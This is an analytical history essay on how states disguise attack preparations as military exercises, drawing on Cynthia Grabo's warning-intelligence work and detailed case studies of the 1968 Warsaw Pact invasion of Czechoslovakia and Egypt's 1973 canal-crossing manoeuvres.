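# Military exercises and routine activity as cover for attack preparations

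## What it means to hide an attack inside an exercise

Exercise cover is the practice of letting an opponent see preparations for an attack but claiming they are for training. A government masses troops near a border, announces manoeuvres, and hopes its neighbour will believe the announcement until the attack is ready. The Soviet Union and its allies did this before they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Egypt did it before its army crossed the Suez Canal in 1973.

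Attackers disguise their preparations as exercises because they can seldom hide a large force. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a shortened public version of her classified textbook from the early 1970s, the American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo calls it virtually impossible to conceal the preparations for a great military operation. An army has to bring up ammunition and fuel, move or alert its units, and often call up hundreds of thousands of reservists. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper on the timing of attacks, Grabo adds that the big movements of troops and supplies often begin weeks or months ahead, and that almost no state hides them entirely. She notes that observers often miss the last steps (staff conferences, the issue of ammunition, the final order) because these need little open activity.

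Intelligence services usually undercount the forces in a buildup, even when they can see it. By Grabo's account, China's deployments to Manchuria before its November 1950 offensive in Korea were probably at least double most estimates. So the defender tends to know that something large is under way without knowing how large it is or what it is for, which leaves room for an innocent explanation.

### Cover and the other ways to mislead

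Grabo divides the means of achieving surprise into five types. *Security* is concealment through censorship, closed roads and travel bans. It is not strictly deception, since nobody gives the victim false information, but it may leave him too uninformed to alert his forces. *Political deception* works through diplomats, official statements and the press. In September 1962 the Soviet news agency TASS declared that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. In November 1956, on the eve of the attack that crushed the Hungarian revolt, Soviet officers opened talks with the Hungarians about withdrawing troops. Political deception takes little effort and rarely leaks, because so few people need to know about it.

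An attacker uses *cover* when he assumes the other side will see the buildup, and gives a reason for it other than aggression. Grabo writes that the most common reason throughout history has been that the troops are "on maneuvers", although an attacker might also cite a riot or a disaster in the border district. *Active deception* means planting false evidence, such as dummy equipment, invented radio networks, forged orders or defectors with a prepared story, so that the victim prepares for the wrong attack or looks for it in the wrong place. In Grabo's remaining category, *confusion and disinformation*, the attacker floods the other side's analysts with contradictory reports until they lose track of the reliable ones.

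An exercise serves as cover when it keeps the victim from fearing an attack that is really being prepared. It can also serve as active deception, by giving him a false fear. Grabo's list of active measures includes conspicuous training for a type of attack that nobody plans, such as an amphibious landing. The Soviet operation that put missiles in Cuba used an exercise story as active deception. According to Kritz (2024), a secondary account, the troops received cold-weather clothing, and their superiors told low-level commanders to expect a strategic exercise in the far north of Russia.

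Grabo thought that cover stories and political deception should be the least difficult forms of deception to see through when a massive buildup is in progress. Yet *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo's 1987 monograph for students, counts describing deployments as exercises among the simple ruses that may still lull suspicion. Both judgements can hold because cover does not have to convince anybody. Some scholars of deception hold that when the victim wants to avoid war, tactics that merely create ambiguity almost always lead him to put off his decisions. Announcing an exercise gives him a second possible explanation for what he sees, and officials who dread ordering a mobilization then have a respectable reason to wait for better evidence. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) criticizes this habit. It argues that the customary division of warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous"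 gives policymakers a false sense of security, and that the search for certainty can have dire consequences.

### Indicators, baselines and warning

The analysts an attacker hopes to mislead work from lists. From about 1948, American agencies listed the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Grabo defines an *indicator* as a known or theoretical step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. Evidence that the adversary is taking that step is an *indication*. *Study in Indications Methodology*, an article on the National Indications Center, the small Washington staff that did this work, describes a list of 123 indicators. One was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface ships, and a Soviet Tu-95 bomber's flight over the American carrier *Constellation* was an indication of it.

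Grabo insists that ticking off entries on a list of indicators has never produced warning. Even a real crisis involves only a small part of a long list, and armies do many of the listed things for ordinary reasons. RAND's *Strategic Warning on NATO's Eastern Flank* therefore asks that indicators have "diagnostic value" and relate to some critical function in the passage from peace to war. An indicator is diagnostic to the extent that it appears before attacks and not at other times. Tanks moving towards a border would be highly diagnostic in a country whose tanks never leave their barracks, but much less so in one where they make the same move every autumn. An attacker who calls the movement an exercise is trying to make it look routine.

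Some attack preparations are hard to explain as part of an exercise. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article about the warning analyst's job, describes a hypothetical case in which a great power exercises its army near a small neighbour. The military analyst counts the units. The indications analyst wonders whether the threat to the neighbour might disguise a surprise attack on the United States, and so asks how many submarines are outside their usual waters, what state the heavy bombers are in, and whether anyone is crating art treasures and moving them out of the great power's capital. The neighbour has no bombers or missiles that could reach the capital, so an exercise on its border would not explain moving the art.

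If tanks roll every autumn, their movement is part of the *baseline*, the level and pattern of activity that a defender treats as normal. Warning analysts mostly look for departures from it. Grabo's rule is that the further an army departs from its normal behaviour, the more likely it is that its leaders plan to use it. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz similarly describes analysts as detecting changes in an opponent's posture that make aggression more likely, without claiming to predict who will do what on which day.

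Defenders take much of their baseline from earlier exercises. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Zapad 2013* (2015), a collection of expert essays on a large Russian exercise, offers its assessment as a reference for judging the next one in the region. This approach is sensible and probably the only one available, but it lets the observed state influence the standard by which others judge it.

The defender wants *warning*, a word that specialists use loosely. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) finds no settled meaning across American intelligence agencies. During the Cold War, *tactical warning* meant notice that the enemy had begun hostilities, given at any moment between the launch of an attack and its arrival. More recent writers have used it for notice days or weeks before a threat materializes, and *strategic warning* for notice months or years ahead. Grabo's 1987 definitions are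 the plainest. Tactical warning comes when the attack is under way, or so close that the attacker cannot call his forces back. Strategic warning comes early enough for the government to respond, by mobilizing or through diplomacy. Proctor quotes John Bird, a former head of the American warning office, as saying that "warning that comes too late is not warning".

Exercise cover mainly undermines strategic warning, but once that fails, the defender is also more likely to misread the final preparations. In June 1950 American intelligence did not expect North Korea to invade the South. When collectors picked up some of the final preparations, analysts took them for "exercises". Grabo blames the earlier disbelief for both the misreading and the thin collection effort. A defender who has already decided that no attack is coming will take the last movements for training, whether or not the attacker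 suggests it.

### What exercises are honestly for

An exercise can hide preparations for an attack only because armies hold exercises constantly, and for good reasons. A corps, a formation of several divisions, cannot learn in a classroom to move and fire together, and a Carnegie Endowment (2017) analysis observed that NATO had let its ability to train and fight at that level wither. Exercises also test mobilization by showing whether reservists report and whether the trucks that the plan takes from local firms turn up. They serve as signals too. The Carnegie analysis recommended that NATO periodically bring large forces together from across Europe and the Atlantic, partly for the "unmistakable deterrent message to Moscow".

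Training, testing mobilization and deterrence all make a genuine exercise look more like preparation for war. Training is most useful when it follows the war plan. Grabo calls armed forces in large degree slaves to their doctrine, meaning that a staff officer will probably do in a crisis what his school taught him, so exercises and real operations follow the same procedures. A mobilization test reveals little unless it actually mobilizes people, and an exercise meant to deter must show the other side forces that could fight.

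Exercises only partly resemble preparations for an attack. Grabo argues that drills rehearse only part of the plan, often as a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staffs practise without most of their troops. Real preparations include things that armies rarely or never do in peacetime. But a defender has to pick those out of a great deal of activity, much of it poorly recorded. Clem's (2018) study of military exercises covers only the major scheduled ones, because smaller tactical training and "snap" inspections, which commanders order without notice to the troops, are difficult to count and even harder to analyse.

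Grabo describes how intelligence analysts disagree when country X has a lot of troops near its border with country Y. Nearly all of them will agree that this deserves watching. Fewer will agree on whether they are looking at a mobilization or an exercise, and fewer still on whether X means to attack, since X might only be putting pressure on Y, running an unusually realistic war game or keeping its options open. Announcing manoeuvres adds to the dispute over mobilization or exercise. If analysts avoid that dispute, they end up reporting that activity is high and the situation tense, which is hard to fault but gives ministers nothing to act on.

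### One false exercise, or many real ones

An attacker can use a single exercise to explain a single buildup. When the defender sees divisions arriving and asks why, he is told that they are training. The story must fit the season, the place and the size of the force, and the attacker must have credibility. In *Deception*, a paper for a seminar of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972, Davis and Grabo argue that a state that lied all the time would lose the credibility that deception requires. They use this argument to explain why many American analysts accepted the Soviet announcements of exercises in the summer of 1968. The analysts had become "conditioned", they write, because for years Moscow had announced its major exercises, and an exercise of some kind had always followed at the stated time and place.

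Repetition can also provide cover, and the attacker may not need to tell any particular lie. Troops come to the border, train and go home, then do the same the next season. *Conditioning* is this harmless repetition, whether deliberate or not. *Habituation* is its effect on observers, who respond less and less to the same signal. After enough rounds, a concentration of troops that would have set off an alert in the first year looks normal. Egypt's manoeuvres along the Suez Canal before October 1973 are the standard example.

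Some states deliberately use repetition to make a defender less alert. The U.S. Army Special Operations Command lists persistent low-level actions that "desensitize observers" among the signs that a state is pursuing its aims by ambiguous means. But repetition can also have this effect unintentionally. Hitler repeatedly postponed his offensive in the west in 1939 and 1940, often for reasons such as weather that had nothing to do with deception. By the time it came, the Dutch had stopped heeding a source who had been right about nearly every date. A government could likewise train its army for years with no intent to deceive, then decide to go to war and find that its neighbour had stopped paying attention to the exercises.

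A defender facing a single false exercise can check whether there is a real exercise behind the announcement and whether it needs so many field hospitals. These checks help less against a long series, because the earlier exercises were genuine and checking them only confirms that they were harmless. Attackers tend to combine the two methods. The false announcements of 1968 were more believable because years of earlier ones had been true.

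A defender cannot treat every exercise as an attack. Large-scale mobilization is expensive, alarms the public and may provoke the strike it is meant to deter, and Grabo warns that an intelligence service that always presented the worst interpretation would lose all credibility. The great majority of exercises are only exercises, so some tolerance is correct. The difficulty is knowing when tolerance of a recurring activity becomes dangerous, which depends on how much the harmless occasions reveal about the next one, and on how much closer each brings the other army to being able to attack before the defender can respond.

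## What an exercise lets an army do in the open: Czechoslovakia, 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party. He began to allow freer speech, give parliament some authority and plan real elections. The Soviet government feared that the reforms would spread, and the Polish and East German governments feared this even more. Late on 20 August the Soviet Union and its partners in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, invaded with about twenty divisions, some 250,000 men.

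Western intelligence watched most of the buildup, and Moscow had announced an exercise for nearly every part of it. The CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, a collection of essays and declassified documents, lists three. Šumava, from 20 to 30 June, exercised headquarters and communications troops. Neman, from 23 July to 10 August, exercised the rear services, which carry, store and repair what an army uses. Sky Shield, from 11 to 20 August, exercised air defence. In the collection's main essay, the CIA historian Donald Steury says all three were designed to mask the buildup. Whether he is right depends on how much of the Soviet army's preparation for the invasion an exercise could explain.

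### The work an invasion required

In a memorandum of 2 August, analysts in the CIA's Office of Strategic Research explained why the Soviet army could not simply drive across the border. Its divisions and armies contained little besides fighting troops, and they relied for most of their supplies on the rear services of the *front*, the level of command above them. Without that support, a division could travel a long way but could fight for only a few days. Outside East Germany, the Soviet army had hardly any working fronts in peacetime. The officers who would staff one worked in the administrative offices of the military districts, and the supply units kept just enough men for the daily upkeep of garrisons.

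The high command therefore had to create most of the support for an invasion, and the analysts listed the steps. It would alert key commanders and detach them from their peacetime duties. It would call up reservists, mostly to form supply units but also to fill out weak combat units. It would take lorries from the civilian economy, often by absorbing a whole transport organization largely intact, and gather railway wagons near the troops and at the border stations where freight changes trains. It could not hide these steps, so it had to give a reason for them.

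| What an invasion required | Exercise that explained it | What the Soviet side did |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and radio links in the country | Šumava | Sent in senior staffs and signal units in June |
| Divisions near the border | Šumava, then Neman | Moved troops into southern Poland in May and many more into Poland and East Germany in late July |
| Reservists and civilian lorries | Neman | Announced the call-up publicly |
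| Supply units, fuel and ammunition transport, railway wagons | Neman | Built up rear services across the western Soviet Union |
| Air forces at readiness | Sky Shield | Had already enlarged its tactical air force near Czechoslovakia by 70 per cent |
| Unusual radio traffic in mid-August | A communications exercise announced on 10 August | Changed its communications before the attack |

Neman matches the analysts' list far better than the other exercises do. Sky Shield matches it most loosely. An air-defence exercise would explain busy airfields and control networks in general, but no document in the collection links a particular aircraft movement to Sky Shield.

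### Šumava: an army enters by invitation

Soviet leaders planned manoeuvres in Czechoslovakia well before they decided to invade it. Mastny (2005), in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, traced the plan through records from both alliances. On 21 April Marshal Ivan Yakubovsky, the Warsaw Pact's Soviet commander, told the East German leader Walter Ulbricht that Moscow would press Prague for permission to hold large manoeuvres there. Moscow hoped the presence of so many foreign troops would frighten the Czechoslovak leader, Alexander Dubček, into abandoning his reforms. His defence minister, Martin Dzúr, resisted because he thought an exercise so soon would be provocative. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then obtained Dubček's consent in Moscow on 4 and 5 May.

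On 29 May Yakubovsky (1968) informed the Polish defence minister, Wojciech Jaruzelski, by secret cipher that he would conduct a command-staff exercise in Poland and Czechoslovakia in June, "with equipment and designated troops". An exercise mainly for headquarters was easy to agree to. The CIA (1968) reported in its bulletin of 15 June that the Pact had brought the exercise forward from the autumn because of the "situation" in Czechoslovakia. According to the bulletin, Soviet signal units would enter the country to keep Czechoslovak formations in touch with forces outside, but no Soviet combat troops would go in. Soviet divisions would take part on the Polish side, and one had already taken up a position on the Czechoslovak border.

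The exercise brought in more than signallers. According to the CIA's chronology, the first Warsaw Pact troops crossed into Czechoslovakia on 31 May, almost three weeks before the exercise formally opened. An analysis dated 2 August lists parts of several divisions, air units and high-level staffs among the forces that had arrived by mid-June "under the guise of exercise".

Šumava nevertheless had a scenario, which Mastny reconstructs from Polish, Czech, Hungarian and East German files. In it, twenty Western divisions, some of them Italian and Austrian, attacked by surprise with as many as 483 nuclear bombs. Eight Czechoslovak divisions failed to hold them. A Soviet and Polish counter-offensive began on the third or fourth day and reached a line through Lunéville and Basel by the sixth. Mastny thinks the organizers wanted the Czechoslovak army to fail so that they could argue it needed Soviet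 help to guard the border. They also withheld information from their allies. Polish troops got in the way of a Czechoslovak reconnaissance battalion, and Yakubovsky discussed neither the assignments nor the results with the allied commanders.

The same files show that the exercise also assigned roles to units that the Pact had earmarked for a possible operation against Czechoslovakia. The East German 7th armoured division was to prepare to move into northern Bohemia, and the 11th motorized rifle division towards Pilsen in the west. With the Czechoslovak government's permission, staff officers could study the roads, towns and radio conditions of a country they might have to occupy.

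The Soviet troops stayed after the exercise officially ended on 30 June. On 12 July CIA analysts wrote that nobody still pretended the units were leaving on time, and that the Czechoslovak government was having to negotiate their removal. Its defence minister claimed that 35 per cent had gone. Yakubovsky had reportedly proposed another exercise in the country for the following month. On 23 July Czechoslovak officers put the number remaining at 5,000 to 6,000, and the last left on 3 August, almost five weeks after the official end. Even then, Western observers noticed that the army had left its route signs in place on the roads leading into Czechoslovakia.

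By keeping its troops in Czechoslovakia after an exercise was due to end, Moscow got for a time the deployment that Prague had refused. According to *From Spring Part One*, the first half of a National Security Agency history, Yakubovsky urged Prague several times during the crisis to accept a "temporary" Soviet deployment, and Prague refused each time. Consent to an exercise was easier to get because an exercise was supposed to end.

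### Neman and Sky Shield: a mobilization with a public announcement

The CIA analysts judged that the troop movements of May and June had been mainly a show of force. The units were in their peacetime form and lacked the support for extended combat. But in mid-July Moscow was calling up reservists and civilian vehicles across the western Soviet Union on a scale the analysts called unprecedented in peacetime.

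On 23 July Moscow openly announced a large rear-services exercise, Neman, in the western Soviet Union, including the mobilization of men and vehicles. It announced the air-defence exercise two days later. Around 28 July troops from the Baltic and Belorussian military districts began entering Poland. Moscow did not explain this movement until 30 July, when it said that Neman now extended to Poland and East Germany. Polish railway wagons had reportedly begun to collect at about the time of the first announcement. No treaty obliged Moscow to announce any of this, since European states did not agree to notify each other of large manoeuvres until 1975.

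A rear-services exercise was good cover for the build-up because its purpose is to practise calling up drivers, seizing lorries and filling depots. Reports of reservists driving lorries west were therefore consistent with both the announced exercise and preparations for an invasion. By 30 July the Soviet Union and its allies had five field armies close to Czechoslovakia. CIA analysts estimated that the new supply and command structure might be large enough to support twice the usual Soviet ground strength in Eastern Europe, although they saw no extensive mobilization of the divisions that the Soviet army kept at low strength.

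Neman officially ended on 10 August, but the forces did not go home. The Pact announced a communications exercise the same day, and Sky Shield began on the 11th, according to the Cryptologic Almanac's *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, the second half of the National Security Agency history. The Soviet Union had a published reason for military activity every day from 23 July until the invasion.

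### What Western intelligence concluded

Steury writes that the CIA warned that the exercises could well be signs of intervention. In the longer version of his essay, also published by the CIA, he cites a memorandum of 13 June for this. The memorandum was written a week before Šumava officially began and almost six weeks before Neman, the exercise that mattered most, so it cannot count as a warning about Neman. It treated the Soviet troops already in the country as a reminder to Dubček of Soviet power. Two days later the CIA's bulletin did mention a fear that Šumava would cover military intervention, but it attributed the fear to the Czechoslovak public, which the Defence Ministry in Prague was trying to calm with a series of statements. Czechoslovak officials were therefore repeating the Soviet explanation, and the bulletin's only reservation was that their vague wording left room for some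 Soviet combat troops to take part.

A month later CIA analysts no longer accepted the explanation. In their memorandum of 12 July, they called the exercises a pretext and the troops a sign that Moscow was ready to intervene if the worst happened. On 17 July the agency's Office of National Estimates told the CIA director, Richard Helms, that it had no way to predict what event might trigger the use of force.

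Neman revived some of the doubt. On 25 July, two days after the announcement, the White House aide Art McCafferty wrote to the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, that he and "the intelligence people" leaned towards an exercise rather than "an actual combat status". The memorandum appears in the notes to Brand's (2020) *Intelligence, warning, and policy*, a study of how the Johnson administration used its intelligence. Also on 25 July, the chairman of NATO's Military Committee concluded that Soviet forces were well placed to intervene, and he doubted that the alliance would get any advance warning.

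Over the next few days, there were reports that the Polish government was under heavy pressure to prepare for an invasion and that five Polish divisions were at a high state of readiness. Parts of three East German divisions moved into restricted areas south of Berlin. American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft flew along the inner German border and could observe about 100 kilometres into East Germany. On 31 July an American attaché saw two large Soviet convoys in central Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces in Hungary moved to their assembly areas. The memorandum of 2 August concluded that, in about two weeks, the Soviet high command appeared to have completed preparations sufficient for intervening "if that is deemed necessary by the political leadership".

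The exercise story delayed the military judgement by little more than a week, and perhaps not at all for the analysts who counted divisions. The surprise on 20 August had other causes. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at the border station of Čierna nad Tisou from 29 July to 1 August, and the Pact's leaders signed a bland joint statement at Bratislava on 3 August. The Soviet press stopped attacking Prague, and most of the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, left for holidays by the Black Sea. On 9 August the CIA's weekly summary carried the headline "Czechoslovakia Wins Respite From the USSR", although the invasion force had not stood down.

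American intelligence had a KH-4B photographic satellite, its best camera, in orbit during these weeks, but satellites of that generation returned their film in canisters, and this one was not recovered until after the invasion. The film showed airfields crowded with aircraft, and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses so that their crews could tell them from identical Czechoslovak ones. Steury thinks the delay hardly mattered, because other sources already showed the mobilization. That is fair for the mobilization, but the crosses were evidence of its purpose, because an exercise inside the Soviet Union would not have explained them. Whether the film could have helped in time depends on when the army painted the crosses, which Steury does not say.

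On 18 August Soviet military radio traffic went silent all over Central Europe. The Cryptologic Almanac reports that Rostow and David McManis, a National Security Agency officer in the White House Situation Room, were convinced that an invasion was imminent but could not predict its date. According to the Almanac, nobody published a formal warning, although the Soviet force posture was higher than even in May and June, because the American military had no system for issuing one. A later scholar thought that the system it eventually built would almost certainly have produced a warning by 19 August. There was also too much to read. The Almanac quotes the intelligence scholar Angelo Codevilla, who thought that the intercepted conversations were relevant but so numerous that they "muddied the water".

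On the morning of 20 August, CIA Director Richard Helms and two senior analysts learned from a news-agency report that the Politburo had interrupted its holidays to meet. Together with the alert in Central Europe, this persuaded them that something was about to happen, most probably an invasion. Helms told President Lyndon Johnson, who answered, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." Johnson knew, as Helms did not, that the American and Soviet governments planned to announce arms-control talks the next day. He therefore had an innocent explanation, unrelated to exercises, for the most telling indicator of the week. At eleven that night, Central European time, Soviet special forces landed at Prague airport. Eleven minutes later, NATO radar operators found that jamming had blanked out the airspace around the city.

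Assessments of this record conflict. Steury calls the summer's strategic warning "ample, precise, and accurate", and Helms told his staff on 22 August that intelligence had basically done its job, citing the memorandum of 2 August. Brand argues that the warnings were neither forceful enough to shake the belief in Soviet restraint nor convincing enough to change policy. An unfinished American post-mortem from November 1968, reproduced in the CIA collection, suggests how both views could be partly right. It found that analysts had correctly distinguished the small deployments of May, the forces in the June exercise and the large mobilization that followed, but could not report when Moscow was taking its decision, when the troops received their orders, or when they began to move. By the earlier definitions, Washington had strategic warning of a capability and almost no tactical warning. The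 headline about a respite suggests that even the strategic warning had weakened by the second week of August.

### Cover or pressure?

Grabo argued in her 1970 article *Soviet Deception in the Czechoslovak Crisis* that the exercises announced in the summer of 1968 were not genuine and that the cover partly worked. Steury relied on the article for his account of the Šumava and Neman exercises. Mastny reads the manoeuvres mainly as pressure on Prague and thinks NATO was right to conclude that the Soviet side had not hidden a possible intervention.

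The archives support Mastny on how the exercises began. Yakubovsky described the plan to Ulbricht as intimidation, and the CIA came close to the same view in May, when it wrote of "saber-rattling". Pressure also explains why the exercise was brought forward by several months during a political crisis and why troops stayed in the country for weeks after the closing date, which an army trying to avoid suspicion would not have done. The Soviet side used other means of pressure too. In July it alleged that American weapons for "counter-revolutionaries" had turned up in a drainage pipe in western Czechoslovakia. This was active deception, but Soviet leaders wanted it to justify a move against Prague rather than to hide one.

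Grabo's description of the exercises as not genuine fits Neman better than Šumava. Although its purpose was dishonest, Šumava had a scenario, work for umpires, and bewildered Hungarian and Polish generals who reported home about it. In Neman the mobilization was real, and the army needed its results to invade.

Soviet records show that on 4 April Defence Minister Andrei Grechko received authority to prepare for an intervention. He issued his first secret orders on 8 April, before Dubček had agreed to any manoeuvres. These were precautions, and Mastny finds that they did not lead directly to the invasion. The Politburo met on 2 and 3 July but could not reach a decision. It met again on 22 July, the day before Moscow announced the Neman exercise, and on 26 and 27 July, when it provisionally chose mid-August for an invasion while continuing to seek a political settlement. On 6 August it decided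 to go ahead unless Prague changed course at the last moment. The leaders of the five invading states gave final approval in Moscow on 18 August.

On these dates, Neman began while the Soviet leadership was still deciding what to do, so it could serve as both a threat and preparation. Sky Shield and the communications exercise came after the decision of 6 August. The case that they were meant as pressure is weaker, because by then the Soviet side was reassuring Prague and Washington. It had withdrawn the last troops of the June exercise, and its press kept quiet until 14 August. A government still trying to frighten Dubček would hardly have done that. The calm may have been sincere in the first days of August, when Soviet leaders apparently believed they had a deal. After the 6th, the calm and the exercises together made an army that already had a conditional order to attack look harmless.

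On 21 August, CIA analysts guessed that a fragile balance within the Soviet leadership had shifted towards those who had always wanted force. Williams (1998), in *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968*, a study of newly opened documents, argues instead that a fairly united Politburo chose to invade because it believed that Dubček and his colleagues were deceiving it. Whichever is right, the West had no access to the Soviet leaders' reasoning. Mastny blames the surprise on a Western belief that the Soviet choice depended on the West's own behaviour, and on the short interval between the final approval and the attack. He adds that even with good intelligence, it is hard to discover the intentions of an adversary who has not yet decided.

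CIA analysts also suggested, in the memorandum of 21 August, that the cost of keeping so large a force assembled might have pushed Soviet leaders either to use it or to disband it. They offered no evidence, and the Politburo records that Mastny and Williams describe give more weight to distrust of Dubček. If the analysts were right, though, Neman both hid the choice between threatening and invading and limited how long Soviet leaders could put it off. It let the army assemble in public without an immediate decision, but the leaders could not keep that force waiting indefinitely.

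## How repeated exercises taught Israel to wait: Egypt, 1973

Egypt's army took much of its doctrine from the Soviet Union, which taught that a large exercise is one of the best ways to disguise the start of a war. Tovy's *From Maneuvers to War* (2018) traces the Egyptian plan for October 1973 to that teaching and compares it with the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Egypt had a harder task. The Czechoslovak army did not fight, whereas Egypt had to cross the Suez Canal against an army that had defeated it three times. Israel had held the eastern bank since it conquered the Sinai peninsula in June 1967, and its soldiers in the Bar-Lev Line, a row of small forts, could watch Egyptian troops on the other side.

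Egypt could not hide an army at the canal, but its plan could succeed even if Israel saw most of the preparations, provided that Israel did not call up its reservists until the last day. Israel held the canal with few troops and relied on reservists, who made up most of its fighting strength. Its generals counted on 24 to 48 hours' warning, during which the reservists would reach the front and the air force would attack the enemy's air defences.

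### The manoeuvres after 1968

The War of Attrition, fought with shelling and air raids along the canal, ended with a ceasefire in August 1970. By then Egypt had begun to hold manoeuvres each spring and autumn under the code name Tahrir, Arabic for "liberation", and it continued them under Anwar Sadat, who became president later that year. In The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, the Israeli historian Zaki Shalom recalls that the Egyptian army held such exercises almost every year. Each time, some Israelis feared that it was secretly preparing to invade Sinai, but no invasion followed.

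Writers on the war commonly say that Egypt called up reservists about twenty times in 1973 before the final call-up, though their counts differ. The number in the last exercise's name does not resolve the difference. Tovy calls the exercise Tahrir 41, while *The Yom Kippur War*, a student paper by Segal, Ahn and Jalota that draws on the memoir of the Egyptian editor Mohamed Heikal, calls it Liberation 23. Two manoeuvres a year from 1968 to 1973 would make at most twelve, so neither number can be a count of the seasonal exercises alone.

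Sadat's speeches followed a similar pattern. He declared 1971 the "year of decision", let it pass without a decision, and threatened war several more times over the next two years. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of essays and declassified documents, describes him as having "cried wolf". In the agency's view, it was reasonable to take the threats as a negotiating tactic and the manoeuvres as a repeat of earlier years' drills.

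Exercises that end harmlessly are weaker evidence about the next one than they seem. Edmondson (2020), in *Deception Through Perception*, an American officer's monograph, writes that Egypt also used its canal exercises to study how Israel would react to a crossing, including where it would send its forces and how long they would take. Meanwhile, Israeli observers were learning to expect the Egyptians to go home afterward.

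### The Concept

Israeli officers had another reason to expect no war, which they called "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not attack until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, above all the airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israel had shown during the War of Attrition that its aircraft could bomb targets deep in Egypt, so an Egyptian government that could not do the same to Israel would presumably hold back. Military intelligence, which drew up the national estimate, thought Egypt would not have the necessary weapons before 1975 or 1976. In April 1973 the chief of staff, David Elazar, and his deputy said they expected no war before the middle of 1977.

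The Concept made sense for a war to recover all of Sinai, but in October 1972 Sadat chose a smaller war. His army would seize a strip eight to twelve kilometres wide on the eastern bank, dig in, and defend it with anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles. Because the army would stay under the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles, it did not need to destroy Israeli airfields. Israeli intelligence had considered what Egypt lacked, but not what it might attempt with the weapons it had.

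### The alert of spring 1973

In April and May 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt meant to attack, probably around the middle of May. Egypt was concentrating artillery and bridging equipment on the western bank. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, put the army on high alert, code-named Blue-White. According to Tovy, the army began to call up reservists, formed a new armoured division, moved its emergency depots nearer the front and revised its plans for fighting on two fronts. Because most Israeli soldiers were civilians with jobs, a call-up damaged the economy, as Macmillan's *Hubris and the October War* notes.

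The head of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, had opposed the alarm, held to the Concept and rated the probability of war as extremely low. The expected date passed, the Egyptian army stood down, and Zeira's reputation rose. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a repost of a Times of Israel article, reports that insiders praised him as the only general who had stayed calm, and that afterwards neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his judgement.

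Zeira may have been right by luck. According to the same article, Sadat did intend to attack in May but postponed the war because his Syrian partner, Hafez Assad, wanted time to absorb new Soviet missiles and tanks. Tovy finds it unclear whether Egypt meant to fight that spring. If the article is correct, Blue-White was a sound response to a real plan, and Israeli leaders learned the wrong lesson from it, as the Dutch had from Hitler's postponements. Sadat would then have conditioned Israel unintentionally, by postponing the war.

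Intended or not, the alert showed that Israel would respond to artillery and bridges on the canal, so Egypt had to persuade Israel not to respond the next time.

### Reading Israel's newspapers

Israel had never issued a formal statement of its security doctrine, so Sadat ordered a study of what its leaders said in public. Israel was due to hold an election in October 1973, and ministers and generals spoke at length in interviews about how unlikely war was and why. A small Egyptian deception team then spent several months giving Israel reasons to keep believing that war was unlikely.

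Much of the team's material concerned the Soviet advisers, whom Sadat had expelled in July 1972. Israeli leaders thought their departure had crippled the Egyptian army, and the team encouraged reports of neglected equipment and gaps in the air defences. In March 1973 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* repeated an American correspondent's report, based on Egyptian sources, that officers in Cairo considered a new war suicidal. That had been roughly true in the months after the expulsion, but the army had since recovered a good deal. The team also spread rumours of a quarrel with Syria, which bore directly on the second part of the Concept, and placed articles arguing that Arab states should put pressure on Washington by withholding oil. From June Sadat spoke more about diplomacy and the economy.

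Tovy notes that Egyptian planners could see whether the deception was working, because the Israeli press reported the Egyptian statements and Israeli officials commented on them. He does not claim that all of Egypt's peaceful conduct was staged. The Egyptian foreign minister met his American counterpart several times in the months before the war and knew nothing of the deception, and Sadat may have kept diplomacy open as a real alternative to war.

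### Tahrir 41, day by day

The autumn exercise was scheduled for 1 to 7 October. Officially, it was for senior headquarters, with some field units taking part. In the scenario, the Egyptian army would cross the canal, destroy the Israeli forts, and reach the international border within seven days. Israel knew the outline and assumed this was the same exercise it had seen in earlier years.

This was a more useful cover story than the rear-services exercise of 1968 because it covered the attack itself. An army rehearsing a canal crossing has a reason to bring boats, bridges, guns and assault troops to the canal. The exercise's stated goal was to conquer Sinai in a week, which Egypt clearly could not do, and Tovy thinks this exaggeration made the activity look even more like an exercise. Egypt's real objective was a small part of the scenario.

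The bridging equipment was the most likely to reveal the planned attack. Moving it in a single convoy would have taken hundreds of vehicles, and Israeli intelligence would be looking for such a convoy. Egypt therefore moved most of it several weeks early, in repeated trips to different parts of the front. Each convoy drove to the canal, hid part of its load near the bank and drove back west. Observers who saw the vehicles leave could not easily tell that they had left equipment behind.

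On 27 September Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists. Zeira found no sign in Sadat's speech that day that war was near. By then, large convoys were arriving at night behind the sand ramparts on the Egyptian side, and tractor noise kept soldiers in the Israeli forts awake.

When the Israeli general staff met on 30 September, it had one report that the Syrian army could go to war without further preparation and another that Egypt would begin a major exercise the next day. The general staff concluded that Egypt was not going to war and that Syria therefore would not start a full-scale war, though it might raid the northern Golan Heights.

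The exercise began on 1 October. On the 2nd, Egyptian warships sailed for the Bab al-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, where they could block shipping bound for Israel. The newspaper Watani reports that Egypt claimed the ships were going to South-East Asia. On the 3rd, the army told its division commanders the date of the war.

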